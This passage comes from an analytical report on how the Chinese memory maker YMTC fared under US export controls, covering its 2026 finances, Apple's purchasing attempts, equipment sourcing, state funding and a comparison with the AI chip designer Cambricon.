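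Revenue rose by 40 percent in 2025, mostly because YMTC made more chips. The estimated number of wafers rose by 37 percent, so revenue per wafer barely changed. In early 2026, the parent's quarterly revenue was almost three times its 2025 average, although its factories were already running at 98 percent of capacity. If YMTC processed a quarter of the nearly 2 million wafers expected for the year, revenue per wafer was about 2.6 times the 2025 figure.

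The gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, supports the same conclusion. In 2025, goods that sold for 100 yuan cost about 65 yuan to make. If prices rose 2.8 times and costs stayed the same, the cost would fall to 23 yuan per 100 yuan of sales, giving almost exactly the 76.8 percent margin that the parent reported. Higher prices alone could therefore explain the margin, without any fall in the cost of making YMTC's chips.

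Counterpoint Research estimates that global NAND revenue grew about 3.5 times in the year to the first quarter of 2026, while YMTC's grew about 5.4 times and its share of revenue rose from 8 to 13 percent. Even if its share had not risen, the industry-wide boom would have more than tripled YMTC's sales.

Better technology probably contributed to YMTC's gain in share. Its bit shipments grew faster over the year than its expected wafer output, which is consistent with a move to denser chips. The difference could also have come from selling old stock or discarding fewer faulty chips. The figures therefore confirm that YMTC can make large amounts of competitive memory, but they cannot measure its technical progress.

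The boom also makes any delay in YMTC's expansion more expensive. YMTC is using 98 percent of its capacity during a shortage, so it could sell more if it had more factories. If the controls kept it from adding production lines in 2023, much of the cost came in 2026, when those lines would have been most profitable. The controls could therefore have seriously harmed YMTC despite its record profits.

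The parent wants to raise 33 billion yuan from its share listing, with 20.8 billion for upgrading production lines and 12.2 billion for research. The Shanghai exchange accepted the application in August, but TechNode's *NAND maker YMTC’s RMB33 billion Shanghai IPO application accepted* (2026) notes that acceptance is not final approval.

### Apple

Bloomberg reported in March 2022 that Apple was considering YMTC as a supplier. Senator Marco Rubio objected the following month, and in September other members of Congress urged the White House to put YMTC on the Entity List. On 17 October Nikkei Asia reported that political pressure had led Apple to shelve its plan to use YMTC's 128-layer chips in iPhones, although the chips had passed Apple's tests.

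This was two months before the Entity List decision, so the listing cannot have caused YMTC to lose the order. The October rule and the Unverified List had appeared ten days before the report and may have influenced Apple, partly by making YMTC a less reliable supplier, but neither prohibited Apple from buying the chips. YMTC lost the order as demand for memory was collapsing, when a large, steady customer would have been especially valuable.

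Apple tried again in 2026, when the memory shortage forced it to raise its prices. ChinaTechNews' *Apple seeks to buy Chinese-made memory chips with lobbying push* (2026), apparently a reprint from The Straits Times, reported in July that Apple was negotiating with YMTC and CXMT, China's leading DRAM maker, to buy chips for devices sold in China. Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, had appealed to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and other officials to limit the political backlash.

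The Defense Department had just made such a deal harder to defend by returning YMTC to its list of Chinese military companies on 8 June 2026. It had added the company in January 2024 and left it off an updated version in February 2026. YMTC has denied supplying technology for military use.

Micron asked the Trump administration to reject Apple's plan, according to iClarified's *Apple and Micron Clash Before Trump Over Blacklisted Chinese Memory Chips* (2026). Micron sells the same kinds of memory, so it had a commercial interest in the plan's rejection. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2024 that Micron had also lobbied in 2022 for restrictions on exports to YMTC. At the end of July, a bipartisan group of senators led by Jim Banks and Chuck Schumer wrote to Cook, asking Apple to commit by 21 August to using neither company's chips. Apple had not responded at the time of NewKerala's *US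 Lawmakers Warn Apple on Chinese Memory Chips* (2026), a report from the Indian news agency IANS.

In August, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told The Wall Street Journal that the administration was "not in favor of that". ChinaTechNews' *Lutnick Draws Red Line* (2026), a repost of a ZeroHedge article about the interview, adds that he had told Apple directly that large American technology companies should not use Chinese memory. However, *Why the US cannot stop Apple buying Chinese memory chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) explains that no rule prevented Apple from buying standard, off-the-shelf chips. Customised chips might still require an export licence.

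At the end of August, CXMT sued the Pentagon over its own military designation. By early December, neither Apple nor YMTC had announced a deal, and the government had not prohibited one.

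## How YMTC kept producing, and how Cambricon compares

After 2022, YMTC ran its factories on American machines it already owned, Japanese and Dutch machines it could still buy, and a growing number of Chinese ones. State investors helped pay for them. The older machines were the main reason its existing lines kept running in 2023 despite heavy losses. Chinese machines are most important to the factory it has been fitting out in 2026. Cambricon had no factories of its own, so it had to recover differently.

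### Preparation and stockpiles

YMTC began a campaign in 2019 to remove American suppliers from its production. More than 800 people at YMTC and its suppliers worked on it full time, according to a Nikkei Asia report that CSIS cites, and YMTC formed several major partnerships with Chinese toolmakers. It also studied where American toolmakers got their parts. Industry sources told CSIS that YMTC tried to buy directly from those toolmakers' foreign suppliers. These purchases would have become more useful after the listing, which did not cover, for example, a pump made in Japan with little American content, even if the pump fitted an American machine.

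The campaign gave YMTC a three-year head start but did not make it independent of American equipment. YMTC cancelled equipment orders in early 2023, during a slump, but it would have had less reason to do so with a replacement for every American machine.

An export ban also leaves chipmakers with the machines they already have. Chipmaking equipment can run for many years if the owner can find spare parts and people to maintain it, and YMTC's high use of its capacity in 2023 suggests that it could find both. Chinese chipmakers had also bought equipment in advance. In July 2024 the chief executives of ASML and ASM, a Dutch maker of deposition machines, told investors that Chinese customers were struggling to "digest" the machines and parts they had bought. CSIS concluded that many machines were probably still waiting to be installed.

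Those remarks were about China as a whole. If YMTC also had machines in storage, they would help explain its output growth in 2025. But stockpiles run out, so they are a poor explanation for an expansion that continues into 2027.

### Japanese, Dutch and indirect supplies

Japan and the Netherlands did not restrict exports of their chipmaking equipment until the second half of 2023, and even then they restricted only certain machines. Tokyo Electron makes both etching and deposition machines, so YMTC had a direct alternative to the American suppliers it had lost. The customer rankings McGuire gave the House suggest YMTC bought a great deal abroad, though the rankings cover a period that began before the listing.

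The evidence that YMTC got supplies through third parties is much weaker. Tom's Hardware's *YMTC moves ahead with third chipmaking fab in Wuhan despite U.S. sanctions* says that YMTC's second factory relied partly on intermediaries for chemicals and maintenance parts, but it cites only "various reports" and names no sellers. Allen's anonymous source, who spoke of shell companies, was no more specific. Both accounts are plausible, but neither shows how much equipment reached YMTC this way or whether YMTC needed it. Buying through an intermediary breaks US law only when US controls cover the item and nobody has obtained the necessary licence.

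Members of Congress have tried to close some of these gaps. Reuters reported in April 2026 that a bipartisan group had just proposed further restrictions on exports of chipmaking tools to China, and the MATCH Act, a 2026 bill, targets the differences between American and allied controls. Such a law would most hurt factories that YMTC has not yet equipped. It would hurt existing lines less unless it also cut off foreign parts and servicing.

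### State money

In March 2023, three months after the listing, Chinese company records showed that investors had agreed to increase YMTC's capital by about 49 billion yuan ($7 billion). The second phase of China's national chip investment fund, often called the Big Fund, accounted for about 12.9 billion yuan of this. The full increase was roughly two and a half times what YMTC's parent lost that year.

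The parent needed outside money. Its profits and losses from 2023 to 2025 added up to a net profit of about 1.8 billion yuan, but from the start of 2023 to March 2026 it spent 96.4 billion yuan on factories, machines and other long-term assets, according to its prospectus. The business generated more cash than its profits suggest, because depreciation reduces profit without using cash, but the 2023 investment still equaled about half of this spending.

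The four largest shareholders own 75 percent of the parent. Two are investment companies from Hubei, the province where YMTC is based, and the other two are the first two phases of the Big Fund. The prospectus traces their money to provincial and city authorities, a local development zone and the national funds. 腾讯科技's *中国存储穿越被围堵的10年* puts total investment in the first three phases of YMTC's factories at more than 270 billion yuan, though some of that may not be state money.

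State funding was probably the main reason YMTC got through 2023, but it could not buy machines that nobody was allowed to sell. The government had financed YMTC from the beginning, so the funding was not purely a response to the controls. By 2026 the company depended on it less. The parent's first-quarter profit was about as large as the 33 billion yuan it hopes to raise from its share listing. 金融界's *长江存储科创板IPO审核状态变更为“已问询”，距受理仅9个工作日* (2026) reported that the listing application had reached the exchange's first round of questions by 3 September.

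YMTC's prospectus ranks geopolitical friction third among the company's special risks, after the need for constant heavy investment and falling prices. It warns that worse trade policies could disrupt purchases of key machines and spare parts, which suggests that YMTC still depends on equipment it could lose access to. A company selling shares has reasons to play down its political problems, so the ranking is weak evidence of how much the Entity List designation hurt YMTC.

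### Chinese equipment and the new factories

People familiar with YMTC's plans told Reuters in April 2026 that more than half of the equipment in its third factory comes from Chinese companies. The Chinese equipment includes critical machines for stacking layers, the part of NAND production where losing American suppliers should have hurt most. The factory was due to start operating in late 2026 and to reach 50,000 wafers a month in 2027, half its eventual capacity.

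YMTC plans two more factories of the same size, although the sources gave no locations or opening dates. The three new factories would together add 300,000 wafers a month to the 200,000 that the two existing ones can process. The existing capacity matches what YMTC planned in 2021 and is somewhat higher than industry estimates of its 2026 output imply.

The figure of more than half applies only to YMTC's third factory. It is also unclear whether the sources meant the number of machines or their value. The two could give very different results, because a lithography machine costs far more than a simple cleaning tool.

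Several Chinese toolmakers now cover the main steps in making NAND. Advanced Micro-Fabrication Equipment (AMEC) specialises in etching and Piotech in deposition, while Naura makes both kinds of machine as well as furnaces and cleaning equipment. Jiemian's *China memory chipmakers expand capacity as prices rebound, supply tightens* reports that AMEC's machine for filling contact holes with tungsten has passed its tests for mass production. TrendForce's *YMTC Deepens Supplier Ties as 17 IC Firms Commit RMB 6B* (2026) reports that AMEC and 16 other chip companies agreed in 2026 to invest more than 6 billion yuan around YMTC's base in Wuhan. One of the 17 supplies power systems for etching and deposition machines, which matters because American controls also restrict the parts that Chinese toolmakers can buy.

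Lithography is the clearest remaining gap. NAND does not need the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines used for the most advanced processors, but YMTC still needs equipment to print circuit patterns, a market dominated by ASML and Japanese companies. China's 2015 industrial plan called for a domestic immersion lithography machine, a less advanced type than EUV, before 2025. Tom's Hardware reports that Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment's version has not worked consistently for finer patterns. YMTC may also need foreign machines for inspection and to make its deepest, narrowest holes, where small errors can ruin a chip.

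YMTC had begun moving to Chinese equipment three years before the listing. The listing probably sped up the move. Reuters' sources said that YMTC had worked more closely with AMEC and other local suppliers since December 2022. The ban left it little choice but to use Chinese equipment where an American machine had no Japanese or Dutch equivalent.

However, Chinese policy also pushed YMTC to buy domestic equipment. Tom's Hardware's *YMTC's third Wuhan fab clears Beijing's 50% local tooling threshold* describes an unwritten government requirement that new chip factories buy at least half their equipment from Chinese companies. YMTC might therefore have bought many of the same machines even if Washington had never listed it.

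BIS did not add CXMT, the DRAM maker, to the Entity List in December 2022 or in the large round of additions two years later. Yet 财联社's *长鑫科技产业链全景扫描* (2026) reports that CXMT uses many machines from the Chinese toolmakers Naura, AMEC and Piotech. American controls may still have encouraged CXMT to buy Chinese machines, because the October 2022 rule also covered advanced DRAM factories. But CXMT's example makes it harder to attribute YMTC's use of Chinese machines to its Entity List entry in particular.

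Chinese toolmakers may eventually gain customers outside China. A 2026 article on the Chinese business site Huxiu says that Samsung and SK Hynix have started testing Chinese equipment in response to YMTC's growing capacity. Testing may not lead to purchases, but sales to either company would give the toolmakers experience with some of the world's most demanding memory manufacturers.

### Patents

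YMTC's early work on bonding wafers gave it patents that its competitors wanted to use. Samsung reportedly took a licence, and South Korean reports in 2025 suggested that SK Hynix might need a similar agreement. According to the prospectus, the group held 5,611 invention patents by March 2026.

In a cross-licence like the one YMTC's parent reported for 2025, each company lets the other use certain patented inventions. Such a licence can protect YMTC's sales from lawsuits by the other company and perhaps bring in fees, but it does not supply machines or the practical knowledge needed to run them. It also does not settle disputes with other competitors. YMTC and Micron were still suing each other over patents in mid-2026, although lawyers working on the share listing considered YMTC unlikely to lose.

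### Cambricon after the listing

A listing can do far more damage to a company that has no factory. BIS listed Hefei Core Storage Electronic on the same day as YMTC and for the same reason. *全球第五大存储厂商宏芯宇递表港交所* (蔡, 2026) reports that the company had 155 employees in 2023 and nine by April 2026, and that it expects to stop selling products by the end of the year. But its parent moved the research staff out of the listed company and became one of the world's largest independent memory suppliers. YMTC could not have moved its factories out of a listed company as easily.

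Cambricon was also subject to footnote 4, under which a foreign factory that uses American machines needs a US licence to make Cambricon's chips. The rule covers TSMC, the Taiwanese company that made some of Cambricon's earlier processors, and every other foreign factory able to make such advanced chips. TSMC can expect BIS to refuse a licence, and it could lose its supply of American equipment if it broke the rule.

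Cambricon could still use processors it had in stock or turn to a Chinese factory. On its face, footnote 4 also covers Chinese factories that use American machines. But the Chinese chipmaker SMIC has been on the Entity List since 2020, so Washington has less leverage over it than over TSMC.

Huawei had already gone through something similar in 2020, when the United States stopped foreign factories from using American technology to make chips designed by its subsidiary HiSilicon. Huawei's revenue fell 28.5 percent the following year, CSIS notes, and it took the company until August 2023 to release another advanced phone processor, this one made by SMIC.

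Cambricon's financial reports show a different pattern. Its revenue was flat before and after the listing, then rose very quickly.

| Period | Revenue (million yuan) | Net profit (million yuan) |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 721 | −825 |
| 2022 | 729 | −1,257 |
| 2023 | 709 | −848 |
| 2024 | 1,174 | −452 |
| January to September 2025 | 4,607 | 1,605 |

The listing did not cause Cambricon's losses, which were already large in 2021. It may have kept revenue from growing in 2023, but annual figures cannot distinguish a shortage of processors from weak demand. About 84 percent of Cambricon's 2024 revenue came in the last three months of the year.

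Limits on Nvidia, the American company that leads the market for AI chips, clearly helped Cambricon. The October 2022 rule stopped Nvidia from selling its best processors in China, and another rule a year later blocked the weaker versions it had designed to replace them. In April 2025 Washington began requiring a licence for the H20, Nvidia's next product for China. Chinese officials then discouraged companies from buying the processors that Nvidia could still sell. In October 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company's share of the Chinese market for advanced AI chips had fallen from 95 percent to zero.

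But the first two restrictions were in place well before Cambricon's sales rose sharply, which suggests that the company also had to wait for manufacturing capacity or for a product that customers wanted. Bloomberg reported in December 2025 that Cambricon relied mainly on SMIC's 7-nanometre process and that only about a fifth of its most advanced processors worked. At that rate, Cambricon needs roughly five times as many wafers as it would if every processor worked, and it has to compete with Huawei for them.

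American policy therefore hurt Cambricon's supply while removing its strongest competitor. Cambricon could become profitable even if China as a whole had fewer good AI processors. Its revenue in the first nine months of 2025 was about $650 million, while Nvidia took in about $17 billion in China, including Hong Kong, in its financial year ending January 2025.

### From NAND to AI chips

YMTC's recovery is only weak evidence that China can do the same with AI processors. Adding NAND layers depends mainly on deposition and etching. Processor designers need more and faster transistors, so manufacturers have to make them smaller. This requires very fine patterns, which are hard to print without the EUV machines that China cannot buy.

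SMIC can make 7-nanometre chips with older lithography machines by printing and etching parts of the pattern separately, but each extra step costs money and creates another chance for error. Industry experts told CSIS in 2023 that Chinese toolmakers could not supply even 10 percent of the kinds of advanced equipment that a 7-nanometre factory needs. By contrast, more than half the equipment in YMTC's newest factory is Chinese. The two figures measure different things, three years apart, but they are consistent with a much larger gap in domestic equipment for logic chips than for memory chips.

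Some of what Chinese toolmakers learn at YMTC should still help SMIC. Printing a fine pattern in several stages requires more etching and deposition, so better Chinese machines for those steps could reduce SMIC's dependence on American and Japanese suppliers, though they would not replace the lithography machine.

YMTC could help Chinese AI companies more directly by making DRAM. According to Reuters, it plans to use part of each of its three new factories for these chips and has sent potential customers samples of low-power DRAM, the kind used in phones. It expected their feedback by the end of 2026 and will use it to decide how much to produce. DRAM depends more on fine patterns than NAND does, so YMTC's success in stacking many layers of NAND does not guarantee success with DRAM.

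AI processors usually need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a stack of DRAM chips joined by thousands of vertical connections and placed next to the processor. The United States restricted exports of HBM to China in December 2024, which makes a Chinese supplier valuable to companies like Cambricon. News reports in September 2025 said YMTC was developing the vertical connections. Its experience of bonding wafers could help with the stacking, but it would first have to make good DRAM in large quantities, and a single faulty chip can ruin an entire stack.
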